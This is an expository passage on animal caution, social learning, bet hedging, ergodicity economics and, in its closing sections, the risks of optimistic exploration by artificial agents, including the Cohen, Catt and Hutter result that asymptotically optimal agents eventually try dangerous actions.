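Rats also do not favor reliable companions when choosing whom to follow. In *Effect of demonstrator reliability and recency of last demonstration on acquisition*, Agee and Monfils (2018) made observer rats ill after they ate the same food as their demonstrator, but the observers relied on that demonstrator no less afterwards. In another experiment, rats learned that one companion ate only nutritious food and another ate harmful food, but showed no preference for the first.

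### Why rats might ignore a sick companion

Rats can tell when a companion is ill, and they learn to avoid a drink they consumed while sharing a cage with a sick rat. Red-winged blackbirds learn to avoid an unpleasant food after seeing another bird react to it once, and day-old chicks can learn in a similar way.

Noble and colleagues used a computer simulation to find out when a rat would benefit from taking a companion's health into account. Up to 500 rats foraged from shared nests. Ten percent of food types were poisonous, and a new type replaced an old one every 16 days. Each rat inherited how readily it ate new foods, whether it smelled its nest-mates' breath, and whether it noticed that they were sick. Successful foragers had more offspring. The researchers varied the chance that a poisonous food would kill the rat instead of making it ill and ran the simulation for more than 80 generations.

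| Chance that a poisonous food kills | Behaviour that evolved |
|---|---|
| Below about 30% | Eat new foods and ignore what others have eaten |
| About 35% to 55% | Prefer foods that healthy rats have eaten, and avoid foods that sick rats have eaten |
| Above about 55% | Prefer whatever other rats have eaten, sick or healthy |

When poisons are deadly, rats rarely meet a sick nest-mate, because most rats that eat poison die before returning to the nest. Suppose 10% of new foods are poisonous and rats try all new foods equally often. If poisons kill 40% of the rats that eat them, a food on a living rat's breath has about a 6% chance of being poisonous. If poisons kill 90%, the chance is only about 1%, and a rat gains little by checking whether its companion is ill. A living rat's breath is a useful guide to which foods are safe because rats that eat the deadliest foods rarely survive to carry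 the smell.

The explanation assumes that most poisons wild rats meet are deadly, and Noble and colleagues say they had too little data on these rats to set the model's values precisely. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with how rats behave. Because rats nibble, they often survive poisons that would have killed them at full dose, and their excellent memory for foods that made them ill would be of little use if poisoned rats nearly always died. Bennett Galef proposes instead that individual defences such as neophobia and a dislike of bitter tastes protect rats so well that they would gain little from also learning aversions from each other.

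### Apes and experienced company

Several of the most inventive species, including wild orangutans, are surprisingly timid about new things. Sofia Forss and others found that wild orangutans were far more wary of novelty than captive ones. One proposed explanation is that such species depend on others to show them what is worth exploring. An ape that avoids anything unfamiliar when alone may readily investigate it once an experienced ape has done so.

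Chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea crack oil-palm nuts with stones. When Dora Biro, Tetsuro Matsuzawa and others gave them coula nuts, which do not grow there, most adults did not try to crack them. One adult female cracked them at once, probably because she had grown up in a community that ate them. Young chimpanzees watched her closely, and some began to crack the nuts too. Young orangutans likewise learn much of what they know about food from their mothers, and beg for pieces of what their mothers are eating.

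Captive apes are much less neophobic than wild ones, and researchers attribute this partly to the people around them, who provide information about what is safe. But captive apes also live without predators and have regular meals, which could explain their boldness on its own. The coula nuts are more direct evidence, although the researchers could not give them to the same chimpanzees without the experienced female there.

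### Why copying alone does not help a population

Copying seems to offer the benefits of exploration without the danger. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that it need not leave a population any better off. In a simplified version of his argument, each animal needs to find the best food, which is worth 10 units. The best food changes from time to time, with a chance u in each generation. Individual learners always find the current best food, but the search costs them 4, so they earn 6. Copiers pay nothing and eat whatever a random member of the previous generation ate. If p is the share of copiers, the chance q that a copier has the right food settles at

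q = (1 − u) × [(1 − p) + p × q]

An animal that copies another's food choice is right only if the food has not changed and the animal it copied either learned for itself or copied and was right.

Suppose u is 0.1. The first copier in a population of individual learners is right 90% of the time and earns 9, so copying spreads. As it does, more animals copy other copiers, whose information may be several generations old. When half of the animals copy, a copier is right 82% of the time and earns 8.2. When about 83% copy, a copier is right only 60% of the time and earns 6, the same as an individual learner. Natural selection then favours neither, and the population earns 6 on average, as it did before anyone copied.

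The result depends on animals copying blindly. If an animal copies first and searches for itself only when the copied food turns out badly, every animal ends up with the right food and nine in ten never have to search, so the average payoff rises to 10 − 0.1 × 4 = 9.6. But the animal must be able to find out safely that the copied food is bad, which is difficult when the food is poisonous.

In 2010 Luke Rendell, Kevin Laland and others tested copying in a computer tournament with 104 entries. Each entry was a strategy for simulated agents choosing among 100 behaviours whose payoffs changed now and then (a restless bandit). In each round an agent could try a random behaviour to learn its payoff ("innovate"), learn from what another agent was doing ("observe"), or use a behaviour it already knew ("exploit"). Only exploiting earned anything. Agents that earned more had more offspring.

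The tournament's winning entry learned almost entirely by observing and gave less weight to older information, although theorists had mostly expected a mixture of innovating and observing to win. Observing did well because agents usually exploited the best behaviour they knew, so anyone who copied them got a behaviour that had already been compared with others, while an innovator got a random one. The results also supported Rogers's point. Entries that relied heavily on observing did well against rivals, but a population using only one top-ranked strategy tended to earn less than a population using only a lower-ranked one.

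Agents had the same small chance of dying in every round whatever they did, so none of the 100 behaviours could kill them. If some behaviours could be fatal, copying would have a further advantage, because the person or animal being copied is still alive. But Rogers's argument would then have a harsher implication, because somebody must risk death to find out which behaviours are safe.

### Monkeys that learned to fear a toy snake

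Animals can learn fears as well as food preferences from one another, and monkeys provide the best evidence that some fears spread more easily than others. Wild-reared rhesus monkeys are usually terrified of snakes, while laboratory-reared ones usually are not. In 1984 Susan Mineka and others let six young laboratory-reared monkeys watch their wild-reared parents react to real and toy snakes. Five of the six soon became intensely afraid of snakes and still were three months later.

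In 1989, Michael Cook and Mineka used edited video to test whether young monkeys learn to fear anything that frightens their parents. They filmed monkeys reacting with fear, then spliced the film so that the same reaction appeared to be to a toy snake in one version and to artificial flowers in another. They measured fear partly by how long a monkey took to reach past the object for food. Monkeys that had watched the snake version became afraid of toy snakes, but those that had watched the flower version did not become afraid of flowers. Monkeys also learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit.

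In a further experiment, each monkey saw both objects, one with a frightened monkey and the other with a calm one. Monkeys that saw fear of the snake and calm with the flowers came to fear snakes, but those that saw the reverse came to fear neither. To test whether the snake was simply more noticeable, Cook and Mineka also used the video images as signals for food. Monkeys learned the flower signal as quickly as the snake signal, which suggests that snakes are easier to connect with fear specifically, much as tastes are easier for rats to connect with illness.

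The groups were small and the experiments compared few objects, so the results do not show which features of a snake matter. But the laboratory-reared monkeys had never encountered a snake or heard stories about one, so they could not have acquired the bias in the most obvious ways that people might.

Watching a calm companion can also protect against fear. When Mineka and Cook first showed monkeys a companion that was relaxed around snakes, most of them did not become afraid of snakes after watching a frightened monkey. Earlier evidence of safety makes a monkey harder to frighten, as with the mouse that had already drunk the grape Kool-Aid.

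### Are people prepared to fear snakes?

In 1971 the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that evolution has prepared people to acquire certain fears. Phobias usually concern a few things, such as snakes, spiders, heights and the dark, and seldom cars or electrical sockets, which are more dangerous to most people today. Seligman thought that people learn prepared fears from very little experience, and that these fears resist reasoning and fade slowly. He used taste aversion as a model.

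Arne Öhman and Mineka developed the idea in 2001 into a theory of a fear module, a brain system that evolved to deal with ancient threats. According to the theory, the module responds selectively to such threats, works automatically, is largely unaffected by conscious thought and relies on its own circuitry, centred on the amygdala. Someone who knows that a snake is harmless may therefore still recoil from it. The module resembles the separate withdrawal system in Mahajan and colleagues' model, except that some hazards set it off more easily than others.

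Öhman and others tested preparedness by showing people pictures of either snakes and spiders or flowers and mushrooms, followed by a mild electric shock. They measured how much people sweated by how well their skin conducted electricity. Then they kept showing the pictures without shocks. In the early experiments, the response faded more slowly for snakes and spiders. This slower fading, called resistance to extinction, became the main laboratory evidence for preparedness in people.

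A 2018 systematic review of these experiments by Fredrik Åhs and others found little consistent support for the effect, which considerably weakens the laboratory case. The review covered sweating in people who looked at pictures and received mild shocks, so it does not overturn the monkey experiments or settle what happens when someone meets a real snake.

Even a reliable effect could have had another explanation. People who fear snakes tend to overestimate how often shocks follow pictures of snakes. Someone who expects a shock after a snake but not after a flower will need to see more shock-free pictures of snakes than of flowers before she relaxes. That expectation is a pessimistic prior about hazard, and she could have learned it from books and other people without a special module.

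Babies have had little time to acquire such beliefs. In 2009 Judy DeLoache and Vanessa LoBue showed infants films of snakes and other animals while playing either a frightened or a happy voice. The infants looked longer at the snakes when the voice was frightened, but the voice made no difference for the other animals. They did not seem afraid of the snakes. LoBue and others later found that toddlers were keen to look at live snakes and spiders behind glass. Six- to nine-month-old infants startled less at a sudden noise when watching snakes than when watching other animals, whereas frightened people startle more. LoBue and Karen Adolph argued in 2019 that infants are not born with these fears, and that what looks like fear is often interest or attention.

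Other results are harder to reconcile with this view. In 2017 Stefanie Hoehl and others found that six-month-olds' pupils widened more at pictures of spiders than of flowers, and more at snakes than at fish. They took this as a sign of stress, although pupils also widen with interest. In 2020 Julie Bertels and others recorded electrical activity from infants' scalps and found a distinct response to snakes appearing among other animals. Infants' brains seem to single out snakes very early, which could make a fear of snakes easier to learn. That would be a weaker form of preparedness than Seligman had in mind, in which people evolved to notice snakes but learn to fear them from other people or bad experiences.

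### New hazards and old defences

The links between caution and particular hazards are strongest for food. Animals avoid bitter tastes from birth, and day-old rats associate illness with taste. There is good evidence that monkeys learn to fear snakes more readily than flowers, but it comes from a few small experiments. In people, the evidence for early attention to snakes is stronger than the evidence for an innate fear of them.

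Animals' responses are not fixed, even to threats their ancestors faced. In *Wild Norway Rats Do Not Avoid Predator Scents When Collecting Food*, Stryjek, Mioduszewska and colleagues (2018) put nine predator scents near food in a place that a wild colony knew well, and the rats did not avoid them. Familiarity with the place may have influenced them more than the smell did. Much natural caution is general, such as nibbling at any new food or waiting until another animal has tried something first. These habits can protect an animal against a hazard its ancestors never met, as long as a small taste does little harm or a companion has survived a larger one.

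Specific defences work on new hazards only if the new hazards resemble old ones in the right way. Nothing in rats' history prepared them for X-rays, but nausea was familiar. When X-rays made Garcia and Koelling's rats ill, the rats mistakenly learned to avoid the sweet water they had drunk, which had done them no harm. In 1978 Ilene Bernstein reported the same mistake in children with cancer, who avoided an unusual flavour of ice cream that they had eaten shortly before chemotherapy.

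People can also learn to notice modern hazards quickly. Isabelle Blanchette found in 2006 that people spotted pictures of guns and syringes among other pictures as quickly as pictures of snakes and spiders. Because people can warn each other in words about dangers such as sockets and traffic, they depend less than other animals on inherited fears.

Rats get no early warning from modern poisons. Traditional baits often failed because a rat that felt ill soon after a nibble avoided the bait from then on. Anticoagulants such as warfarin cause internal bleeding that takes days to make a rat ill, and rats connect illness only with food eaten within about the previous six hours. A rat that nibbles such a bait still feels well, so it eats more and returns to the nest with the bait's smell on its breath, which should make its nest-mates more willing to eat it.

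## Seeds that wait: spreading risk across generations

A rat that eats warfarin may die, but relatives with the same inherited habits may live and breed. A habit spreads if the animals or plants that inherit it leave more descendants over many generations, even if it kills some of them. How much individual danger a lineage can bear depends on how its growth compounds across generations. The simplest case is a plant that lives for a single season.

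### Desert annuals in good and bad years

A desert annual sprouts, flowers, sets seed and dies within months. If the rain stops after its seeds have sprouted, the seedlings may die before producing seeds of their own. Many seeds stay dormant for another year or longer, even when the soil is wet. The biologist Dan Cohen modelled this trade-off in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966). In his model, a seed either germinates, with a yield that depends on the weather, or waits in the soil, where some seeds die. He worked out what share should germinate for the plant's descendants to increase fastest in the long run.

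Suppose good and bad years are equally likely and seeds have no cue to which is coming. Germinating seeds multiply by 2.5 in a good year and by 0.3 in a bad one, while dormant seeds neither multiply nor die. If all the seeds germinate every year, the population tends to shrink over time, even though the average yearly factor is (2.5 + 0.3) / 2 = 1.4. Each year's factor multiplies the result of the year before, so after one good year and one bad one, 100 seeds become 100 × 2.5 × 0.3 = 75.

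The number that describes long-run growth is the geometric mean, the constant yearly factor that would give the same final result:

geometric mean = (factor in year 1 × factor in year 2 × … × factor in year T)^(1/T)

Here it is √(2.5 × 0.3) = 0.87, so the lineage shrinks by about 13% a year.

| Seeds that germinate | Good year | Bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | 100 seeds after five good and five bad years |
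|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.87 | 24 |
| Half | 1.75 | 0.65 | 1.2 | 1.07 | 190 |
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 |

A lineage that holds back half of its seeds grows by about 7% a year, although it would shrink if all its seeds germinated and would never grow if they all stayed dormant. Biologists call this bet hedging, which means giving up some average success in return for less variation between years.

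The arithmetic mean is misleading because a few very lucky lineages account for much of it. If many lineages each start with 100 seeds and germinate all their seeds every year for ten years, each with its own weather, they end with about 2,900 seeds on average, but about 62% of them end with fewer than 100. One in 1,024 has ten good years in a row and ends with about 950,000 seeds. These lineages contribute about a third of the average.

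With these numbers the best share to germinate is 38%, though half does almost as well. Above 76%, the lineage shrinks. More generally, Cohen's model shows that a plant should hold some seeds back when a dormant seed's chance of surviving the year is lower than the average yield of a germinating seed but higher than the harmonic mean of that yield. (The harmonic mean is one divided by the average of one-over-the-yield, which weights bad years heavily.) In the example, the harmonic mean is 0.54 and every dormant seed survives, so some should wait. If more than half of the dormant seeds died each year, all of the seeds should germinate, even though the lineage would then be dying out.

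### Seed banks in the field

Ecologists have tracked desert annuals on Tumamoc Hill in Tucson, Arizona, for decades. Seed production there varies from year to year mainly with rainfall in the growing season, and some species are much more sensitive to rain than others. If dormancy is a hedge, the sensitive species should keep more of their seeds dormant. The Desert Laboratory's *Bet hedging seed banks*, which draws on 21 years of records, reports that they do. The page presents this as proof that delayed germination is bet hedging, but the evidence is weaker than that, because species that differ in their response to rain may also differ in other ways that affect germination.

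In 2014, Jennifer Gremer and Lawrence Venable used the same long-term records for a more demanding test. They built population models for 12 common species, calculated the germination share that natural selection should favour in each, and compared it with the share seen in the field. Delayed germination met the criteria for bet hedging in all 12, but the predicted shares matched the observed ones well only when the models included crowding. In a good year, many seeds sprout at once and compete, so each seedling yields less than it would alone. A plant that holds seeds back therefore gives up less in a good year than a model without crowding predicts.

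Real seeds also have more information than the ones in the example. In later work on the same plants, Gremer, Venable and a co-worker found that the plants benefited from varying when they germinated, which suggests that the seeds respond to some cue about the season ahead. The cue was imperfect, so the plants still needed to hedge. Hedging also does not explain every seed bank. A study of 20 populations of a Californian annual, *Clarkia xantiana*, using 15 years of monitoring, found that bet hedging was not enough to explain how its seeds germinate.

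### Bacteria that switch at random

Field studies can show that a hedge would be useful, but they cannot show it evolving. In *Experimental evolution of bet hedging*, Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2009) observed this evolution in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. They repeatedly changed the bacteria's surroundings and kept only cells that formed colonies of a new appearance. At first the bacteria adapted by mutation, with each new form replacing the last. Then, in some of the populations, a type appeared whose cells switched randomly between two forms without further mutation, so some of its cells already had the form that would be selected next.

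The switching cells turned an outer capsule on and off. They differed from their ancestor by nine mutations, the last of which caused the switching, according to Innovations Report's *Bacteria Expect the Unexpected*. Leiden University's *Bacteria evolve gambling behaviour* (2009) explains that this mutation changed one of the 6.7 million letters in the bacterium's DNA, but that the switching type needed the earlier mutations to grow fast enough to be noticed.

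The experiment shows that random switching can arise quickly from ordinary mutation and selection. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens in nature, because the researchers' rule rewarded novelty in every round, and few natural environments select so strongly against common types. However, *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* (Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues, 2011) describes such switching as common among bacteria in unpredictable conditions.

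### Independent and shared risk

In the seed example, a bad year hits every germinating seed at once. Suppose instead that the weather is the same every year but the ground is patchy. Each seed has an even chance of landing on a damp spot, where it multiplies by 2.5, or a dry one, where it multiplies by 0.3. An individual seed faces the same odds as before, but in a large lineage about half of the seeds land on damp ground every year, so the lineage multiplies by about 1.4 each year and never has a bad one. A lineage whose seeds all germinate will then outgrow any lineage that keeps some dormant.

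The two cases fit into one formula:

long-run growth rate = average over years of ln(average number of offspring per individual in that year)

Luck that affects individuals independently goes into the inner average, where good and bad cancel out. Luck that affects everyone together goes into the outer average, where the logarithm makes bad years count for more than good years of the same size. Heller and Nehama describe it as a standard result that selection favours a logarithmic attitude to shared risk and a neutral attitude to independent risk, and they trace it to work by Lewontin and Cohen in 1969 and by the economist Arthur Robson.

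Robson (1996), in *A Biological Basis for Expected and Non-expected Utility*, asked which attitude to risk would leave the most descendants. In a constant environment, the most successful type maximises its expected number of offspring. In a variable environment, it is less averse to independent risk than to risk that is correlated across all individuals, and it can even choose a gamble that is worse for the individual in every respect. Suppose one option yields 2.5 or 0.3 offspring on a coin toss shared by everyone, and another yields 2.3 or 0.2 on a separate toss for each individual. The first option is better for any one individual, but a lineage that takes it shrinks by 13% per generation in the long run, while a lineage that takes the second grows by 25%.

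Shared risk is most dangerous when it can wipe out a whole population. In *Impatience and aggregate risk*, the economist Jason Collins discusses a population that either doubles or disappears, although its expected size stays constant. If each individual independently has an even chance of leaving two offspring or none, a large population stays about the same size. If a single coin toss decides for everyone each year, the population doubles or dies out, and only one in 1,024 such populations is expected to survive ten years.

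Independent luck averages out only in large numbers. A lineage of three birds can disappear through three unrelated accidents, so independent risks matter more to small populations than the formula implies. For shared risks, *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* separates environmental variation, which raises or lowers birth and death rates for a while, from natural disasters, which cut the population suddenly. When only the rates vary, growth accumulates smoothly and depends on the average rate. In that model, selection therefore produces a special aversion to shared risk only where there are disasters. A drought that kills most seedlings in a week is closer to a disaster than a cool summer in which birds lay slightly fewer eggs.

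### Optimism about survival

An animal often cannot reliably estimate its own risk of dying. In *It is optimal to be optimistic about survival*, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2012) modelled selection across all the environments such an animal's ancestors met, some safer than others. They concluded that the animal should act as if its risk were lower than the average across those environments.

An invented example shows why. Suppose an animal has a 10% risk of death each year in half of the places where it might live and a 50% risk in the other half, an average of 30%. It can put everything into breeding now and leave four offspring, or breed slowly and leave one a year for as long as it lives. If the risk were 30% everywhere, it could expect to live about 3.3 years, so it should breed now. But it can expect ten years in the safe places and two in the dangerous ones, an average of six, so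 it should breed slowly, as it should if the risk were about 17% everywhere.

This is because plans for next year matter only to an animal that is still alive then, and the survivors are mostly animals in safe places. Survivors' experience was misleading in the games with extinction because it left out the dead, but the same bias is useful here because only survivors have further decisions to make.

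This kind of optimism is easy to confuse with boldness, but it may make an animal more cautious. An animal that expects six more years has more to lose than one that expects three, so it should take more care around an avoidable danger such as a strange object. But it also has longer to use anything it learns. McNamara and colleagues' result concerns background risk, which the animal cannot change, and does not imply that an animal should assume an unfamiliar thing is harmless. In *Is optimism optimal?*, Houston, Trimmer and colleagues complain that biologists often leave "optimism" and "pessimism" poorly defined, which invites this confusion.

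*Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* makes the opposite case, arguing that selection should make organisms give bad outcomes extra weight. Of the three strategies it compares, all with the same average fertility, the least variable has the highest fitness. The argument rests on the fact that multiplying by zero erases all earlier growth. A lineage that doubles in 99 years out of 100 and dies out in the other has an annual growth factor with an arithmetic mean of 1.98 but a geometric mean of zero.

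Herders in Kenya's dry north face a milder version of the problem. Goat herds grow three times as fast as camel herds, even after accounting for drought deaths, but a drought is much more likely to ruin a herder who keeps only goats. The pessimistic and optimistic arguments are compatible because one is about choosing between options with variable results and the other is about how long a life to plan for.

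A 2022 simulation described by Utah State University tested optimism in exploration more directly. Simulated foragers that were mildly optimistic about unvisited places were healthier, lived longer and reproduced more. Extreme optimists and extreme pessimists tended to starve younger. The proposed explanation is that optimists explored more and so found better patches of food. However, starvation killed far more of the animals than predators did, and a world with more predators might have favoured the pessimists.

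### A coin that multiplies wealth

The physicist Ole Peters has applied the arithmetic of the seeds to money. Suppose a coin toss raises your wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. The average gain is 5%, but one head and one tail leave you with 1.5 × 0.6 = 90% of what you had, a loss of about 5% per toss. Most people who keep playing lose nearly everything. Collins suggests in *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics* that this may be why many people sensibly refuse such bets.

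Peters calls his approach ergodicity economics. He calls a quantity ergodic if its average across many people equals its average for one person over a long time. Computer scientists use the word differently, for worlds in which a learner can always get back to where it was. Money that grows by multiplication is not ergodic, and Peters proposes that people maximise the growth of their wealth over time. The best way to do that is to value money in proportion to its amount when gains and losses add to wealth, and by its logarithm when they multiply it. Collins (2024) recounts in *The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics* that Peters holds that expected utility theory is fatally flawed and that economists do not need psychology to explain how people treat risk.

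Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested the idea on 18 people in Copenhagen over two days. Participants started each day with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155, and first watched how different images changed their money. On one day, nine images added or subtracted fixed amounts of up to 428 kroner. On the other, nine different images multiplied the total by between about a half and about two. Participants then made 312 choices between gambles, each made up of two images with an even chance of either, without seeing the results. At the end of the day, the computer played out ten of the chosen gambles for real money, and a participant could leave with as much as $750 in all.

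The researchers summarised each person's attitude to risk with a number η, in a standard formula for the value of wealth x:

value = (x^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η), or ln x when η = 1

Someone with η = 0 values money in proportion to its amount, and someone with η = 1 values it by its logarithm. Suppose they choose between two gambles on 1,000 kroner, each with equal odds. The first halves or doubles the money, and the second leaves it unchanged or adds 20%. Someone with η = 0 prefers the first, which averages 1,250 kroner against 1,100. Someone with η = 1 prefers the second, because the first produces no long-run growth when repeated.

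Peters's theory predicts that η should rise by 1 from the adding day to the multiplying day. Meder and colleagues found an average rise of 1.001, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.17. η rose in every participant, and the participants closest to the predicted values chose gambles with faster growth. The results fit the theory less well for the 25 choices a day on which the two attitudes led to different choices. On the multiplying day, people made the logarithmic choice 72% of the time, as predicted. On the adding day they made it 49% of the time, although the theory predicts a preference for the other choice.

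A simpler explanation also fits the main result. The nine images were evenly spaced in kroner on the adding day and evenly spaced in logarithms on the multiplying day. A participant who only ranked the images from worst to best, and chose the gamble whose two images had the higher combined rank, would appear to have η = 0 on the first day and η = 1 on the second, even if she knew nothing about growth. Meder and colleagues make no claim beyond these participants and this task, and call for replication at other centres.

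In July 2026, Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues reported a second test, part of a larger programme, in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*. Each choice immediately changed the participant's wealth, and their preregistered analyses strongly supported the predicted shift. The design is better, but Peters and Oliver Hulme, the senior researcher on the Copenhagen study, co-wrote the paper, so there is still no independent replication. In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues asked people to state their choices and found that time pressure changed them only when gambles multiplied wealth. This suggests that people treat the two kinds of gamble differently, but doesn't show that they maximise growth.

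Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang defended expected utility theory in a 2020 reply to Peters. They object that the theory never assumed that averages across outcomes equal averages over time, and that only Peters's theory needs such assumptions. Expected utility applies to a single choice as well as to a long series. They also argue that growth rates can predict people's preferences wrongly. Suppose, for example, that someone with £10,000 is offered a gift of £10 million that carries a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything. A strict growth maximiser would refuse, because any chance of ending with zero makes the geometric mean zero, but almost everyone else would accept.

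This objection is persuasive against growth as a complete theory of choice. The experiments support the narrower claim that people become more cautious when gains and losses multiply. The evolutionary argument also supports Peters less directly than the shared arithmetic suggests. If each person's number of offspring depended on their own coin toss, selection would favour people who took the bet, because their lineage would grow by 5% a generation.

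### Explorers that die

The risks of exploring are often independent, so one young mouse may find a barn full of grain on the same night that another meets a cat. Suppose that each animal that stays at home leaves one offspring, while an explorer has a 70% chance of leaving two and a 30% chance of dying first. Explorers leave 1.4 offspring on average, so exploring spreads through a large population even though 30% of explorers die. An animal that cared only about staying alive would never leave home. Exploration rates in nature are therefore not set to keep each individual safe, and a species can thrive while its members explore at a rate that is dangerous for each of them.

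A lineage loses all the young that a dead explorer would have had, so selection still favours less exploration as the danger rises. Hedging also improves a lineage's chances of survival without guaranteeing it. The Max Planck Society's *Bacteria expect the unexpected* (2009) describes a strategy in which some offspring are less likely to survive but the survival of the species "is guaranteed", which is too strong. Ten bad years in a row would reduce the half-germinating lineage from 100 seeds to about one.

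The result also changes if the danger strikes all explorers together. Suppose that in 30% of generations every explorer dies, and in the other 70% every explorer leaves two offspring. If all the animals explore, the first bad generation ends the lineage. Growth is fastest when 40% explore, at about 9% a generation, so selection would favour a mixture, much like the mix of brave and timid animals that fluctuating conditions can maintain. The lineage survives bad generations only because some animals stay at home. A group whose members all behave alike, as identical copies of a machine might, would lack that protection.

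## Should a capable artificial agent be optimistic about the unknown?

The case for building optimism into an artificial agent starts with living learners, which already have something like it. People pick the lesser-known slot machine more often when they can use what they learn. Mice keep returning to a toy that never gives them food, and wild rats eventually eat unfamiliar food. None of these learners can recover from a fatal mistake, yet most live long enough to use what they find, because hazard priors, withdrawal and the example of parents and companions limit their curiosity. Shen and Dayan's model of the mouse combines an exploration bonus with a pessimistic belief about predators, and an engineer could do the same in an artificial agent.

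Caution alone also does harm. The timid mice never found out that long visits to the toy were safe. A warehouse robot that refuses to try new routes may keep bumping into people on a crowded one because it never discovers the empty corridor next door. If this argument is right, an agent that is optimistic only where its hazard beliefs, withdrawal system and teachers allow should be able to learn and survive as animals do.

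### What natural selection paid for

Animals' survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because today's animals descend from those that survived exploration long enough to breed. Their prior beliefs about hazards seem well judged partly because animals with worse ones left fewer descendants. An engineer can easily copy the uncertainty bonus, which is one term in a formula, but the hazard beliefs that limit it are harder to copy, and in animals they took many generations of deaths to shape.

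Those beliefs also suit the hazards of the past. A rat's habit of nibbling and waiting protects it from poisons that act within hours but not from warfarin, which takes days to act. An agent that manages computers or money would face many hazards that give no early symptom, such as deleting the only backup of a database, which causes no trouble until somebody needs the backup.

The laboratory evidence for an exploration bonus comes mostly from games in which participants have little to lose. A participant who risks a quarter of a cent on an unfamiliar machine reveals little about what she would do if the machine could kill her. In Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts's board game, where players could lose real money, a penalty for poorly known odds described their choices better than a bonus did.

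Animals spread their losses over many individuals, whereas copies of one program may all make the same mistake. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each tries something with a 1% chance of disaster. If the risks are independent, about ten copies fail. If disaster depends on whether a belief they all share is wrong, there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

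Defenders of optimism can reasonably argue that a company could let one copy of an agent try an unfamiliar action while the others wait, share what it learns, and restore it from a backup if it is lost, but this works only if the explorer bears the harm. The company would be doing deliberately what a species does by accident. A bird that eats a poisonous berry dies, whereas a program that tries an unfamiliar dose or trading strategy harms the patient or investor and is itself undamaged. Natural selection worked against reckless birds because they left fewer offspring. A reckless program faces no similar penalty unless its designers create one.

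### One hundred untried actions

If each untried action has the same independent chance p of being fatal, the chance of surviving n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each untried action has an independent 1% chance of causing disaster, an agent that tries 100 of them has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of surviving. Its chance of survival falls below one half at the 69th action. UCB1 plays every arm once before it calculates any scores, so with 100 such arms it would have a 63% chance of disaster before its exploration bonus affected any choice. For the agent to have a 99% chance of surviving all 100 actions, the risk per action would have to be about 0.01%.

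An agent cannot easily establish by trial that the danger is as low as 0.01% per action. If it has survived 100 actions, it has good grounds to reject a danger above about 3%, because only 5% of learners would survive that many at 3%. To be equally confident that the danger is below 0.01%, it would need about 30,000 safe trials of the same kind.

Accurate beliefs about hazards make exploration safer. If the agent can recognise and avoid nine out of ten fatal actions beforehand, the chance that each remaining action is fatal falls to about 0.1%, and the agent's chance of surviving 100 of them rises to about 90%. Most of the safety in this example comes from what the agent knew before it started exploring, and the size of its exploration bonus affects only how soon it tries the remaining actions.

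### An agent that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that exploring less and less over time does not make optimism harmless for an asymptotically optimal agent. Such an agent's expected reward from its present position gets ever closer to the most that any policy could earn from there. An agent that has fallen into a trap can still meet this standard, just as a learner in Hell can count as a success under the scoring rule. The standard is still demanding, because the agent must be certain to reach it in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including worlds that change over time and worlds where actions cannot be undone.

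Suppose a capable agent has pressed a red button ten times, gained nothing and decided never to press it again. A computer could simulate a world that has been identical to this one so far, but in which the eleventh press brings the maximum reward for ever. The agent has no evidence that it is not in that world, where it would miss the reward by never pressing again. The same reasoning applies after any number of unrewarded presses. To be certain of becoming optimal in every world, the agent must therefore keep trying every course of action for as long as the opportunity recurs, although the attempts may become very rare.

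If one of those courses of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has at most about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts. With endless attempts, destruction is certain. The agent can avoid it only if the opportunities stop, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They compare this to a mental hospital that bans pens, which makes patients safer by limiting what they can do.

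As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could only find out by jumping. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to settle the question.

The proof assumes that no course of action in the real world leads to nearly maximal reward for ever, which the researchers call the No Heaven assumption. An agent that found such a course could stop exploring. The assumption is mild, and Cohen and colleagues note that the known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without it. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced one of these agents, Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn from doing so.

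The theorem sets no time limit, so the agent's destruction could take longer than any machine's working life, and few practical systems are guaranteed to be optimal in every computable world. But the proof works for any event, not only the agent's own destruction, so a disaster that kills bystanders and leaves the agent intact would also either happen or become impossible for the agent to cause.

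The theorem is an argument against exploration that continues however strong the evidence of danger. It does not rule out an exploration bonus that beliefs about hazards can permanently outweigh, because an agent with such a bonus has given up the guarantee. An agent can even explore with no bonus at all. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another may give 1 from some unknown time onwards, or never. Rewards count for 10% less with each step of delay. An agent that maximises its expected reward tries the uncertain action at the start, because one attempt raises the value of its prospects from 0.5 to 0.59. If it tries at step 100 and fails, another attempt would lower that value to at most 0.46, so it stops for good. It may miss the larger reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider stopping reasonable, given what exploring forever leads to.

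### A pessimist with a mentor

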